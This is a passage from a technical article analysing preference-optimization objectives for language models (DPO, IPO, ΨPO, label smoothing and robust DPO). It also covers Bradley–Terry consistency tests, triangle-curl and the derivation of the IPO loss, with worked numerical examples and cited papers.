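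Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, object more generally that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent overfitting in either RLHF or DPO when the data cover some responses poorly. They assume bounded true rewards, so no true preference is certain, and the overfitting comes from errors in the estimated rewards of responses that πref seldom produces. With rewards between 0 and 1 and τ = 0.1, the KL penalty allows the optimal policy to raise a response's probability by a factor of up to e^10, about 22,000. Adding a χ² penalty, which grows faster when a rare response becomes common, lowers the limit to about 11.

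This objection also applies to the identity. Its rewards are win rates, which also lie between 0 and 1, so at τ = 0.1 it permits the same factor of 22,000. A bounded Ψ keeps one unanimous label from overriding τ altogether, but it does little about a moderately wrong win rate for a rarely compared response.

### Early stopping, clipping and label smoothing

The identity is not the only way to get a bounded result, and some of the others keep most of the logit's shape.

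Early stopping, which Azar and colleagues mention as standard practice, ends training before the policy reaches the optimum and leaves Ψ unchanged. In DPO, the strength of the update from a pair is proportional to 1 minus the implied preference probability for the recorded winner. This factor starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.2 when the implied probability reaches 0.8 and to 0.01 when it reaches 0.99, so the policy approaches the extreme more and more slowly. If training stops at an implied probability of 0.99, the log-ratio gap between the two responses is 4.6/τ, so τ has an effect again. This is consistent with what Hu and colleagues remark, that DPO models still reflect πref in practice, and more so at higher regularization strength. They attribute this to implicit constraints such as early stopping and weight decay, which pulls a model's parameters toward zero.

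When a developer stops training early, the final policy depends on the learning rate and the number of updates as well as on Ψ and τ, and is no longer the closed-form optimum. *Common Learning Constraints Alter Interpretations of Direct Preference Optimization* makes the related point that constraints such as early stopping change how one should read DPO's derivation from RLHF.

Short training also hides differences between transforms. When the log-ratio gap is small, DPO's logistic loss is nearly quadratic and, up to an additive constant and an overall factor, matches the IPO loss with τ replaced by τ/4, the same factor of 4 as in the slopes. The two losses separate only when the gap grows.

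*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) reports experiments consistent with this. Im and Li trained Llama-3.1-8B for two epochs on Anthropic datasets of statements that do or do not express a given behavior, reversing between 0% and 50% of the labels. Accuracy declined similarly under DPO, IPO and a third loss, SLiC. The amount of noise the model tolerated clearly depended on how well its internal representations separated the two kinds of statement. But accuracy measures only which response the trained model favors relative to πref, not by how much. An extreme policy would score the same as a moderate one with the same ranking, so the result provides little evidence about whether τ still works.

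Clipping p to the range from ε to 1−ε before taking the logit bounds the transform directly. With ε = 0.01, every preference above 0.99 counts as 0.99. Huang and colleagues instead clip the gap between the implied rewards of two responses, limiting it to twice the assumed range of the true reward. A pair beyond this limit stops contributing to the update. Its loss no longer widens the gap, but it doesn't shrink it either, so the limit doesn't determine where the policy ends up.

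Label smoothing avoids the flat stretch. It replaces a label of 1 with 1−ε and a label of 0 with ε. If the true preference is p, the average smoothed label is (1−ε)p + ε(1−p), or ε + (1−2ε)p, and the transform becomes

Ψ(p) = logit(ε + (1−2ε)p).

This function stays between −log((1−ε)/ε) and log((1−ε)/ε). With ε = 0.1, the limits are ±2.20, and the slope rises only from 3.2 at p = 1/2 to 8.9 at p = 1. In the two-response case at τ = 1, the policy then gives a unanimously preferred response 90% probability instead of 100%. With ε = 0.01, the limits are ±4.60.

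By varying ε, a developer can choose any degree of sensitivity between those of the logit and the identity. At ε = 0, the transform is the logit. As ε approaches 1/2, the smoothed probability stays close to 1/2, where the logit is almost a straight line with slope 4, so the transform approaches 4(1−2ε)(p − 1/2). This is the identity apart from a scale that τ can absorb.

Smoothing the labels in DPO gives exactly this ΨPO optimum when there are two responses. With more responses, the optima can differ, because smoothed probabilities generally violate the Bradley–Terry model even if the original ones follow it. For the earlier responses C, D and E, smoothing with ε = 0.1 changes the odds of 1.5 and 2.33 to 1.38 and 1.94. Under Bradley–Terry, the smoothed odds of C over E would be the product of these, 2.68, but they are 2.60. DPO then finds the best overall fit to the three pairs.

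### What happened when researchers smoothed labels

Müller and colleagues studied label smoothing for ordinary classifiers in 2019. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues credit its use in DPO to a 2023 note by Mitchell, a co-author of the DPO paper, who named the method conservative DPO. They object that the method biases the result when the labels are noisy. If everyone prefers y but annotators make mistakes 10% of the time, the observed share preferring y is 0.9. Smoothing with ε = 0.1 lowers it to 0.82, although the aim was to recover the true share of 1.

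Their alternative, robust DPO, instead moves observed preference shares away from 1/2. It subtracts the expected effect of mistakes from the loss, which is equivalent to replacing an observed share q with (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε) before taking the logit. When ε = 0.1, an observed share of 0.8 becomes 0.875, and 0.9 becomes 1.

| Method | Movie reviews, 40% of labels reversed: mean reward | Dialogue, GPT-2 Large: improvement over starting model | Dialogue, Llama-2-7B: improvement over starting model |
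|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.88 | 22.2% | 45.8% |
| Conservative DPO | 0.83 | 18.3% | 39.2% |
| Robust DPO | 0.99 | 24.3% | 51.2% |
| IPO | 0.82 | not tested | not tested |

The dialogue results are improvements in win rate against the responses that raters chose, using Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and ε = 0.1. Smoothing did worse than plain DPO in all three columns, and IPO did no better than smoothing. In the movie-review task, however, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues raised the mean reward from 0.78 to 0.87 by applying smoothing to the reward model in RLHF.

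These figures do not refute the weak-regularization argument. Smoothing and the identity are both meant to keep the policy closer to πref, but rewards and win rates do not measure how far it moved. Smoothing also shrinks every update by a constant, so the policy learns less in the same number of steps. If ε was set to the reversal rate of 0.4 in the movie-review task, conservative DPO's target was an implied preference of only 0.52 on pairs with a clear winner. A fair test would tune τ separately for each method and compare the methods at the same KL divergence.

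Robust DPO has the opposite weakness. Its transform reaches infinity at an observed share of 1−ε, before raters are unanimous, and for a single hard label the loss falls without limit as the gap grows. It also treats dissent as error. That suits labels that an experimenter reversed at random, but if 10% of people really prefer the other response, the method removes their preference. Im and Li (2025) cite estimates that more than a quarter of the labels in Anthropic's dataset are noisy, and in such data mistakes and real disagreement are hard to tell apart.

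Another limitation of a single ε is that it turns every label of 1 into the same soft label, whether the pair was a near tie or a clear win. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) uses an estimated preference probability for each pair to scale the update. A pair with a soft label of 0.55 then contributes very little, while a pair at 0.95 contributes almost as much as before. The scaling leaves the logit's behavior near 1 mostly unchanged.

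Recent methods also correct pairs individually. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) learns a weight for each training example. *PLC-DPO* (2026) observes that most existing methods, including smoothing, focus more on labels that are either right or reversed than on pairs where neither response is better. The right soft label for such a pair is 1/2, which neither a uniform ε below 1/2 nor a different Ψ can produce from a single judgment.

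### The case for the logit

A bounded transform also discards information that may matter. Suppose one rater in 100 rejects a medical answer because it omits a dangerous drug interaction, while only one in 10,000 rejects another answer. The two answers' preference probabilities against some fixed alternative are then 0.99 and 0.9999. These differ by 0.0099 under the identity transform but by about 4.6 under the logit, which is also about the logit difference between 0.5 and 0.99.

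In the next table, µ always draws the same opponent. Each entry is the factor by which training changes the odds of a response relative to one that ties with the opponent, with τ matched at p = 1/2.

| Ψ | τ | p = 0.001 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.99 | p = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 0.25 | 0.136 | 0.141 | 7.1 | 7.4 |
| Logarithm | 0.5 | 0.000004 | 0.0004 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| Logit | 1 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 99 | 9,999 |
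| Logit clipped to 0.01–0.99 | 1 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 99 | 99 |
| Smoothed logit, ε = 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.010 | 0.019 | 54 | 108 |

The identity gives nearly equal weight to the two medical answers, while the logit favors the safer one by about 100 to 1. The left side of the table may matter more for safety. If 999 raters in 1,000 reject a response, the identity still leaves it with 14% of its original odds relative to a response that ties. Lowering τ would suppress it further, but would also move the policy further on every contested prompt. The logarithm suppresses bad responses even more than the logit does. With a fixed opponent, it also adds little reward as preference approaches unanimity, but this means it cannot distinguish the two medical answers.

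Using the logit's extra resolution near certainty takes a lot of data. A response with a true preference probability of 0.99 wins all of 100 comparisons 37% of the time, so 100 labels cannot reliably distinguish it from one at 0.9999, which loses only once in 10,000 comparisons on average. Dissenting labels must also reflect actual failures, because if the one dissenting rater in 100 clicked the wrong button, the logit amplifies that mistake.

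The Bradley–Terry model needs fewer comparisons because it combines results across pairs. If y beats z with probability 0.99 and z beats w with probability 0.99, the odds multiply to 9,801 to 1, so the model gives a probability of 0.9999 that y beats w, without thousands of direct comparisons between y and w.

The same multiplication spreads errors. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) gives an example with three options. In the data, the first beats the second with probability 0.99, and the second beats the third with probability 0.02. Two trained models both learn the 0.02 correctly, but one puts the first probability at 0.9999 and the other at 0.9801. Their predictions on the training pairs are almost identical. On the unseen pair, however, the first model predicts that the first option beats the third with probability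 0.995, and the second model predicts 0.50. (The paper gives 0.96 for the first model, but its own formula yields 0.995.) Xu and Kankanhalli prove that this sensitivity arises not only for the sigmoid but for any smooth, symmetric and strictly increasing function of score differences that approaches 0 and 1 at the ends.

Xu and Kankanhalli also looked for the effect in a language model. They built datasets of stated preferences among dogs, cats and birds, holding the preference probability for one pair at 0.99, varying it for a second pair from 0 to 1, and leaving out the third pair. When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on these data with DPO, a fairly small change in the data sometimes switched the model from almost never favoring one animal to almost always favoring it. Some of the jumps occurred where the theory did not predict them, which they suggest may be due to the model's existing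 biases or to difficulties in optimization.

They conclude that developers must either accept less robust predictions or weaken near-certain preferences, depending on the model's purpose. Keeping strong preferences may suit a model that only has to suppress unsafe behavior in a narrow domain, where developers can collect enough comparisons to check the extremes. They consider it better to weaken strong preferences in a general-purpose model, which has to rank many pairs that no rater has seen.

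## Checking the Bradley–Terry assumption and what happens when it fails

DPO and RLHF share their optimum with the logit transform only if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. Anyone who knows the preference probabilities can check this by addition. Take three responses, go around them in a circle, and add up the log-odds of each against the next:

logit p(y₁ ≻ y₂) + logit p(y₂ ≻ y₃) + logit p(y₃ ≻ y₁).

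Under Bradley–Terry, each term is a difference between two scores. Every score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum is zero.

### The three-response test

For the earlier responses C, D and E, with p(C ≻ D) = 0.6, p(D ≻ E) = 0.7 and p(C ≻ E) = 0.778, the sum is 0.405 + 0.847 − 1.253, which is zero up to rounding. If p(C ≻ E) rises to 0.9, the last term becomes −2.197 and the sum is −0.944. The preferences then fail the test even though they are consistently ordered, with raters still preferring C to D and D to E, and preferring C to E more strongly than they prefer C to D or D to E.

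Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) also prove the converse in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, showing that suitable scores exist if the sum is zero for every three responses. For any fixed response y₀, the score of each response y can be logit p(y ≻ y₀). Because the sum is zero for y, y′ and y₀, the log-odds of y against y′ equal the difference between their scores. This construction uses only triangles that contain y₀, so for ten responses, 36 of the 120 triangles are enough. This number also equals the 45 pairwise probabilities minus the nine free scores.

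A mixed population of raters can fail the test even if every group in it passes. Suppose half the raters have scores of 4, 2 and 0 for three responses, and the other half choose at random. Each half follows Bradley–Terry. Over the whole population, the first response beats the second with probability 0.69, and the second beats the third with the same probability. Bradley–Terry then requires the first to beat the third with probability 0.83, but the actual figure is 0.74.

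The test needs many labels per pair. With 100 labels on each pair in the altered C, D, E example, the standard error of the sum is about 0.45, so a true value of −0.94 is only about two standard errors from zero. Most preference datasets have one label per pair, which makes every observed log-odds infinite. A developer would have to apply the test to probabilities from a trained model that can represent violations of Bradley–Terry. A standard reward model always passes because it computes every preference probability from a difference of scores.

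### Triangle-curl

Wills and colleagues define the triangle-curl to measure how far a whole set of preferences departs from Bradley–Terry. It is the squared sum around a triangle, averaged over prompts and over three responses drawn independently from µ. Without squaring, the sums for the two directions around each triangle would cancel because they have opposite signs. Triangle-curl is zero exactly when the preferences follow Bradley–Terry, except possibly on pairs that µ never produces.

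In the altered example with a uniform µ, three draws give three different responses 2/9 of the time. Triples with a repeated response contribute zero, so the triangle-curl is 2/9 × 0.944², or about 0.20.

The measure is highly sensitive to near-certain preferences because it uses log-odds. If p(C ≻ E) rises again, from 0.9 to 0.999, the triangle-curl increases from 0.20 to 7.1. The triangle-curl is not finite when the preference is unanimous, a case Wills and colleagues exclude by assumption. They leave a practical estimator to future work. Any estimator would have to correct for plug-in bias, because noise in the sum inflates its square on average.

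### What misspecification costs

Wills and colleagues measure the cost as excess risk. This is the average logistic loss of a set of scores minus the loss of a predictor that knows every preference probability. They prove that the lowest excess risk within any class of score functions is at most

1/8 × (squared error in approximating the ideal scores) + 1/24 × (triangle-curl).

The ideal score for each response here is its mean log-odds against opponents drawn from µ. The constants come from two facts. First, the curvature of the logistic loss never exceeds 1/4, so an error of e in a log-odds adds at most e²/8 to the loss. Second, the mean log-odds leave a mean squared error of exactly one third of the triangle-curl, the minimum for any choice of scores.

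If all true and fitted preference probabilities lie between δ and 1−δ, the curvature is at least δ², and the excess risk is at least δ²/6 times the triangle-curl.

For the altered example, these bounds are about 0.0003 and 0.0083. Fitting the three scores numerically gives an actual excess risk of 0.0052. With p(C ≻ E) = 0.999, the upper bound grows to 0.30, but the excess risk is 0.033. So triangle-curl detects a violation reliably, but the upper bound can greatly overstate the excess risk when preferences are close to certain.

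Neither a larger model nor more data removes this error, because even the best available scores get some probabilities wrong. For ReLU networks, a standard type of neural network, Wills and colleagues show that the approximation term shrinks toward zero as depth and width increase. The triangle-curl term stays the same, since it depends only on the raters and on µ. The lower bound shows that some error remains at any network size when scores are clipped and preferences are bounded away from 0 and 1. Their result for finite datasets adds an estimation error, which falls with more labels but can grow with the size of the network.

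A model that takes both responses as input and predicts the preference probability p directly can avoid the error that arises when the Bradley–Terry assumption fails. ΨPO can use such a model because it doesn't require the probabilities to come from scores.

A policy with excess risk can still rank responses correctly. Wills and colleagues also define contextual preference accuracy, which is how often the policy, compared with πref, raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other. The shortfall from the best possible accuracy is at most √2 times the square root of the excess risk. For an excess risk of 0.0052, this allows a loss of 10 percentage points, but the actual loss in the example is zero because the fitted scores still rank C above D and D above E. The fit does distort the strength of the preferences, giving probabilities of 0.65, 0.75 and 0.85 instead of 0.6,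 0.7 and 0.9.

### When the assumption holds

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) starts from the recorded data instead of the raters. Each record consists of a prompt, a winning response and a losing response. The paper proves that if the winner and loser are independent given the prompt, the preferences in the data follow Bradley–Terry exactly. The score of a response y is then log(p₊(y)/p₋(y)), where p₊ and p₋ are the distributions of winners and losers.

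Suppose a strong model writes all the winners and a weak model writes all the losers. The strong model answers A 80% of the time, the weak model answers A 30% of the time, and both answer B otherwise. Among pairs that contain both answers, A wins with probability 0.56/(0.56 + 0.06), or 0.90, which matches the score formula.

Pukdee and colleagues note that developers can enforce this condition by using separate generators for good and bad responses. The datasets for Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 described earlier, which pair a large model's responses with a small model's, come close to this design. The optimal policy for DPO on such data is proportional to πref(y) × (p₊(y)/p₋(y))^(1/τ). The Bradley–Terry model is then correct for the labels, but the labels indicate which model wrote each response, so passing the test gives no information about human preferences.

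Conversely, if preferences follow Bradley–Terry, some distribution of independent winners and losers reproduces them, though the actual dataset need not have that form. When people judge two samples from the same model, the procedure does not guarantee Bradley–Terry, so it is an assumption about the raters.

### Three targets that come apart

When Bradley–Terry fails, three quantities that otherwise rank responses identically can rank them differently. Each best approximates the preferences using a single score per response, but by a different criterion.

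| Target | Method | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Mean log-odds | ΨPO with the logit | Least squares on the log-odds |
| Bradley–Terry fit | RLHF and DPO | KL divergence between true and fitted preferences |
| Win rate | IPO | Least squares on the probabilities |

In *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026) rank language models on leaderboards by the least-squares projection of log-odds. They recommend this projection as a Bradley–Terry-like score that remains well defined when the Bradley–Terry model is false, provided that estimated probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 are first moved away from those limits. When all pairs are weighted equally, their projection is the mean log-odds under a uniform µ. They treat the win rate, which they call the Borda score, as a separate target, and note that no ranking method is best on every criterion.

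Applying the same least-squares argument to p − 1/2 gives the win rate minus 1/2. Pukdee and colleagues show that the usual logistic loss for the Bradley–Terry fit is, up to a constant, the KL divergence between the true and fitted preferences on each pair, weighted by how often that pair appears in the data.

Each entry in the next table is the lead of one response over another in the altered example, with µ uniform. The win-rate differences are multiplied by 4 to match the scale of log-odds near p = 1/2.

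| | C over D | D over E | C over E |
|---|---|---|---|
| True log-odds | 0.41 | 0.85 | 2.20 |
| Mean log-odds | 0.72 | 1.16 | 1.88 |
| Bradley–Terry fit | 0.62 | 1.10 | 1.73 |
| Win rate × 4 | 0.53 | 0.93 | 1.47 |

The mean log-odds differ from each true value by 0.315, a third of the triangle sum. The Bradley–Terry fit matches the strong preference for C over E less closely, because the logistic loss penalizes errors in log-odds less when the probability is already high.

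### The Bradley–Terry fit ranks by win rate

The three targets agree on the order of C, D and E, but the agreement between the Bradley–Terry fit and the win rate is no accident. Assume that both responses in each pair come independently from µ, that the scores are unrestricted, and that finite best scores exist. Wills and colleagues give the derivative of the expected logistic loss on a pair with respect to the score gap. It is the fitted preference probability minus the true one, σ(s(y) − s(y′)) − p(y ≻ y′). Changing s(y) changes the gap in every pair that contains y, so at the minimum the derivatives for y must average to zero:

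average over y′ from µ of σ(s(y) − s(y′)) = average over y′ from µ of p(y ≻ y′).

The right-hand side is the win rate of y. To read the left-hand side, define G(t) as the average of σ(t − s(y′)) over µ. The condition then becomes

G(s(y)) = win rate of y.

G is the same function for every response, and it is strictly increasing because the sigmoid is. One response therefore has a higher fitted score than another exactly when it has a higher win rate, whether or not Bradley–Terry holds.

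Under these conditions, DPO and IPO always rank responses in the same order and differ only in how far they move the policy, but ΨPO with the logit can rank them differently. Calling DPO "ΨPO with the logit" is therefore correct under Bradley–Terry but not in general, and no other fixed Ψ matches DPO in general. DPO gives equal scores to responses with equal win rates, and only a linear Ψ does this for all preferences. But with only two responses, DPO's score gap is logit(p), which is not linear in p.

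This result agrees with work in social choice theory. *Mind the Gap* (Mohri and Zhong, 2026) summarizes a finding by Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang that DPO effectively acts as a Borda count. The derivation above shows that this is true of the order DPO produces, but not of the scores.

Ranking by win rate can also be less accurate than ranking by a different set of scores. In the earlier example of H, J and K, the order H, J, K agrees with the majority on every pair, but DPO puts J first because J has the highest win rate. Wills and colleagues prove that minimizing the logistic loss also maximizes accuracy, but only for predictors that can assign any log-odds to any pair, so the guarantee does not extend to log-odds computed from scores.

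When Bradley–Terry fails, the result of DPO also depends on which pairs are labeled, so it matters whether the two responses in each pair are drawn independently. Suppose C beats D, D beats E, and E beats C, each with probability 0.9. If all three pairs are equally common, the responses have equal win rates, so their fitted scores are equal and DPO leaves πref unchanged. If the dataset never compares C with E, the fit multiplies the odds for the other two pairs and predicts that C beats E with probability 0.988, although 90% of raters prefer E. If Bradley–Terry held, leaving out that pair would not change the fitted scores.

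Mohri and Zhong note that methods that classify pairs directly can represent a cycle, but only by giving up on a reward model.

### Whether DPO and RLHF still agree

DPO and RLHF still have the same optimal policy whenever finite best scores exist, even when DPO differs from ΨPO with the logit. This follows from Proposition 4 of Azar and colleagues, mentioned earlier.

The proof pairs each reward r with its optimal RLHF policy π_r. Substituting π_r into the DPO loss gives exactly the Bradley–Terry loss of r, because the normalizing constant cancels. Every policy π that gives positive probability to the same responses as πref is π_r for some r, namely r(y) = τ log(π(y)/πref(y)). If some policy had a lower DPO loss than the one RLHF finds, its reward would have a lower Bradley–Terry loss than the reward that minimizes that loss, which is a contradiction. The proof uses Bradley–Terry only as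 a loss function, so it doesn't assume that the raters' preferences follow the model.

Finite scores exist unless the responses can be split into two groups where one group wins every comparison against the other. The proposition also assumes that the policy can represent any reward. Wills and colleagues cite work by Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee showing that a restricted policy class can prevent DPO from representing the true reward even when Bradley–Terry holds.

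Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, dispute the equivalence on other grounds. They assume Bradley–Terry and argue that DPO's derivation needs an unstated condition: the optimal RLHF policy must give the preferred response y⁺ a higher probability than the rejected response y⁻. This holds only if

log[πref(y⁺)/πref(y⁻)] > −(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻))/τ.

The condition fails if πref favors the rejected response too strongly. Yang and colleagues state that RLHF and DPO then optimize fundamentally different objectives, in that RLHF pursues absolute alignment with human preferences while DPO pursues only an advantage relative to πref.

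To test the claim, suppose 80% of raters prefer A to B, πref produces A 1% of the time and B otherwise, and τ = 1. The score gap is 1.39 and the reference log-odds are −4.60, so the condition fails. RLHF's optimal log-odds are −4.60 + 1.39 = −3.21, which gives A a probability of 3.9%. At that policy, DPO's implied preference is σ(−3.21 + 4.60) = 0.8, the true value, so the same policy minimizes the expected DPO loss even though it favors the response that most raters reject. The derivation of DPO uses the formula for the optimal policy and does not require that policy to rank A above B.

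The condition of Yang and colleagues therefore determines only whether the shared optimum gives the preferred response the higher probability, which is still worth knowing. In this example, the condition holds when τ is below about 0.30, and at τ = 0.1 the optimal policy produces A more than 99.9% of the time. Yang and colleagues are also right that the DPO loss can fall while the policy still favors the rejected response.

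They add that DPO's updates weaken as training proceeds, which can leave a policy stuck in that region. How much they weaken depends on τ. If A is the recorded winner, by the time the policy reaches even odds, the weight on the pair falls from 0.5 to 0.01 with τ = 1, but only to 0.39 with τ = 0.1. To rule out such policies, Yang and colleagues add explicit constraints to the RLHF objective. These constraints change the target for both methods, and the case for adding them does not depend on the methods having different optima.

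### The four-response example

Azar and colleagues' grid of preference probabilities for four responses violates Bradley–Terry clearly enough to compare all three targets. Each entry is the probability that the row's response beats the column's response.

| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | y₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| y₂ | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| y₃ | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
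| y₄ | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The first three responses form a cycle, and their log-odds sum to 6.79. Responses y₁, y₂ and y₄ have a consistent order, with y₄ first and y₂ last, but their log-odds sum to 4.60. With a uniform µ, the triangle-curl is about 6.5.

| Response | Win rate | Mean log-odds | Bradley–Terry fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 0.4975 | 0.60 | −0.02 |
| y₂ | 0.3775 | −1.15 | −0.54 |
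| y₃ | 0.4375 | −0.27 | −0.28 |
| y₄ | 0.6875 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

All three targets rank y₄ first. With a uniform πref and τ = 0.1, the optimal policy produces y₄ 78% of the time for IPO, 90% for ΨPO with the logit, and over 99.9% for DPO. For the printed grid, the DPO optimum makes y₄ about 5,000 times as likely as y₁, whereas Azar and colleagues report that DPO picks y₁ at this τ. The example therefore does not show that DPO's objective favors y₁.

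The 0.99 has little effect on the fit. The fitted probability that y₁ beats y₂ is only 0.63, because y₁ loses to y₃, y₃ loses to y₂, and one set of scores has to account for all three results.

Replacing 0.99 with a large enough value produces the reversal, but only for the mean log-odds. Let q be the probability that y₁ beats y₂. The mean log-odds are (logit(q) − 2 log 3)/4 for y₁ and (3 log 3)/4 for y₄. They are equal when logit(q) = 5 log 3, which corresponds to odds of 3⁵ = 243 to 1, or q = 243/244 ≈ 0.996. Above that value, ΨPO with the logit ranks y₁ above y₄. At q = 0.999 and τ = 0.1, it makes y₁ about 34 times as likely as y₄, while DPO still makes y₄ about 4,500 times as likely as y₁.

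Even at q = 1, y₁ has a win rate of only 0.5, compared with 0.6875 for y₄, so IPO and DPO still rank y₄ first. The mean log-odds of y₁ are infinite at q = 1, so KL regularization has no effect on ΨPO with the logit. DPO's optimal scores are still finite because y₂ sometimes beats y₃ and y₃ sometimes beats y₁. The objection that one unanimous preference overrides τ therefore always applies to the logit transform, but it applies to DPO only when no such chain of wins leads from the loser back to the winner.

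## Estimating the objective from labelled comparisons

The ΨPO objective depends on preference probabilities, but a dataset contains hard labels, usually one per pair. When Ψ is the identity, the labels can replace the probabilities, so IPO can train directly on recorded comparisons. For almost any other Ψ, a developer needs repeated labels for each pair or a model that predicts the preference probability.

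### What a single label can estimate

A hard label I equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its average is p. This makes it an unbiased estimate of p, meaning that it is noisy but correct on average. Applying Ψ to the label gives a different average:

E[Ψ(I)] = pΨ(1) + (1−p)Ψ(0) = Ψ(0) + [Ψ(1) − Ψ(0)] p.

When Ψ is applied to raw 0/1 labels, its expected value is Ψ(0) + p(Ψ(1) − Ψ(0)), which is linear in p. The shape of Ψ between 0 and 1 has no effect because a label never takes those values. The constant Ψ(0) drops out of the optimal policy, and the factor Ψ(1) − Ψ(0) only rescales τ, so any bounded Ψ applied to raw labels reduces to the identity. The step at 1/2 becomes the identity with the same τ. The logit with its input clipped to 0.01–0.99 runs from −4.60 to 4.60 and becomes the identity with τ divided by 9.19. Without clipping, the logit of a label is plus or minus infinity.

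DPO also trains on single labels, but it recovers the log-odds when the Bradley–Terry model holds. If the policy implies a preference probability of q, the loss on one label is −I log q − (1−I) log(1−q). This is linear in I, so a single label gives an unbiased estimate of the expected loss, and DPO never has to estimate logit(p) for a pair. The logit appears only at the minimum of the expected loss, where q = p and the policy's implied log-odds therefore equal logit(p). The policy reaches that minimum only by pooling labels from many comparisons.

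### Several labels per pair

Collecting more labels for each pair allows unbiased estimates of more transforms, but not of the logit, which is not a polynomial. *V-ECE* (2026), a paper on measuring the calibration of classifiers, proves a classical result that it credits to Halmos (1946). With n independent labels, the functions of p that have an unbiased estimator are exactly the polynomials of degree at most n. No other function has one because an estimator assigns a value to each possible number of wins, and the probability of j wins in n labels is a multiple of p^j (1−p)^(n−j). The estimator's expected value is therefore a sum of multiples of these terms, which is a polynomial of degree at most n.

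The logit, the logarithm, the step and the clipped logit are not polynomials, so no fixed number of labels gives an unbiased estimate of any of them. *On the Non-Existence of Unbiased Estimators in Constrained Estimation Problems* (2016) cites the odds, p/(1−p), as a textbook example of a quantity with no unbiased estimator.

*Proper losses for discrete generative models* (2022) gives the best unbiased estimator for powers of p. If y wins t of m comparisons, the estimate of p² is t(t−1)/[m(m−1)], and higher powers follow the same pattern. Applied to Ψ(p) = 3p² − 2p³ with three labels, the formula gives 0 for zero or one win and 1 for two or three wins, which is the majority vote. Recording only the majority verdict of three raters therefore applies this transform to the preference probability, and IPO trained on such data optimizes ΨPO with this Ψ. A preference probability of 0.6 then counts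 as 0.648, and 0.8 counts as 0.896. With more raters per vote, the transform approaches a step function at p = 1/2.

The polynomial limit applies when the number of labels is fixed in advance. *Online Learning of Noisy Data with Kernels* (2010) avoids it by drawing a random number of samples. For the logit, one can keep asking raters until someone disagrees with the first. If m raters, including the first, agreed before that, the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m is an unbiased estimate of logit(p), with a plus sign if they chose y and a minus sign if they chose y′. This scheme combines two runs of inverse binomial sampling, which *Unbiased and efficient log-likelihood estimation with inverse binomial sampling* (van Opheusden, Acerbi and Ma, 2020) applies to models that are easier to simulate than to solve. The scheme needs 5.25 labels on average when p = 0.8 and 100 when p = 0.99, and it never ends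 when raters are unanimous. An existing dataset with one label per pair doesn't have enough labels to use it.

### Deriving the IPO loss

For the identity, one label per pair is enough, and Azar and colleagues derive a loss that uses it. Write ℓ(y) for log[π(y)/πref(y)], h(y, y′) for the log-ratio gap ℓ(y) − ℓ(y′), and w(y) for the win rate of y. By the ratio formula, the optimal policy satisfies

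h(y, y′) = [w(y) − w(y′)]/τ

for every pair. Azar and colleagues combine these equations into one squared loss, the average over y and y′ drawn from µ of

( h(y, y′) − [w(y) − w(y′)]/τ )².

The loss is zero at the optimal policy. If µ and πref cover the same responses, the loss has no other local or global minimum among policies that cover those responses.

The win rates are unknown, so the next step replaces their difference with the label:

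( h(y, y′) − I(y, y′)/τ )².

For an individual pair this looks wrong. In the original example of C, D and E, the win rates of C and D differ by 0.093, but the label for C against D averages 0.6. Proposition 3 of the paper nevertheless proves that the two losses are equal up to a constant. When both squares are expanded, h² appears in each, and the terms without h do not depend on the policy. Only the products with h need to match. With win rates, the average product is

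E[h(y, y′)(w(y) − w(y′))] = 2E[ℓ(y)w(y)] − 2E[ℓ(y)]E[w(y)] = E[(2w(y) − 1)ℓ(y)],

because the average win rate under µ is 1/2. With labels, it is

E[h(y, y′) I(y, y′)] = E[ℓ(y)w(y)] − E[ℓ(y′)(1 − w(y′))] = E[(2w(y) − 1)ℓ(y)].

The label can replace the difference in win rates because h splits into one term for each response. Each term is multiplied only by the average label over that response's opponents, and this average is a win rate.

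Finally, each recorded comparison enters the loss twice, once with the winner first and a label of 1, and once with the loser first and a label of 0. Reversing the order changes the sign of h, so the average of the two terms is ½[(h − 1/τ)² + h²]. This equals (h − 1/(2τ))² plus a constant. The IPO loss is therefore the average over recorded comparisons of

( h(y⁺, y⁻) − 1/(2τ) )².

The conference version of the paper multiplies this loss by τ. In the preprint, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023) leave the factor out, as does *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024). The factor does not move the minimum, but it scales the gradients. At the start of training, the slope of the loss with respect to h is −1 with the factor and −1/τ without it, so at τ = 0.1 a learning rate tuned for one version may be ten times too large or too small for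 the other.

Every recorded win has the same target gap. At τ = 0.1 the target is 5, which multiplies the odds of the winner over the loser by about 148. In the sky example, 80% of raters prefer A, so the target for A's gap is 5 in 80% of the labels and −5 in the rest. The squared loss is lowest at the average target over the labels, which is 3, the same value as in the closed form.

This target is relative to the reference policy. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that if πref favors the loser by a factor of more than e^(1/(2τ)), a policy with zero IPO loss still favors the loser. At τ = 0.1, the threshold is the same factor of 148. For two 200-token responses, a 2.5% difference in average probability per token is enough to reach it.

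### Where the proof needs independent responses

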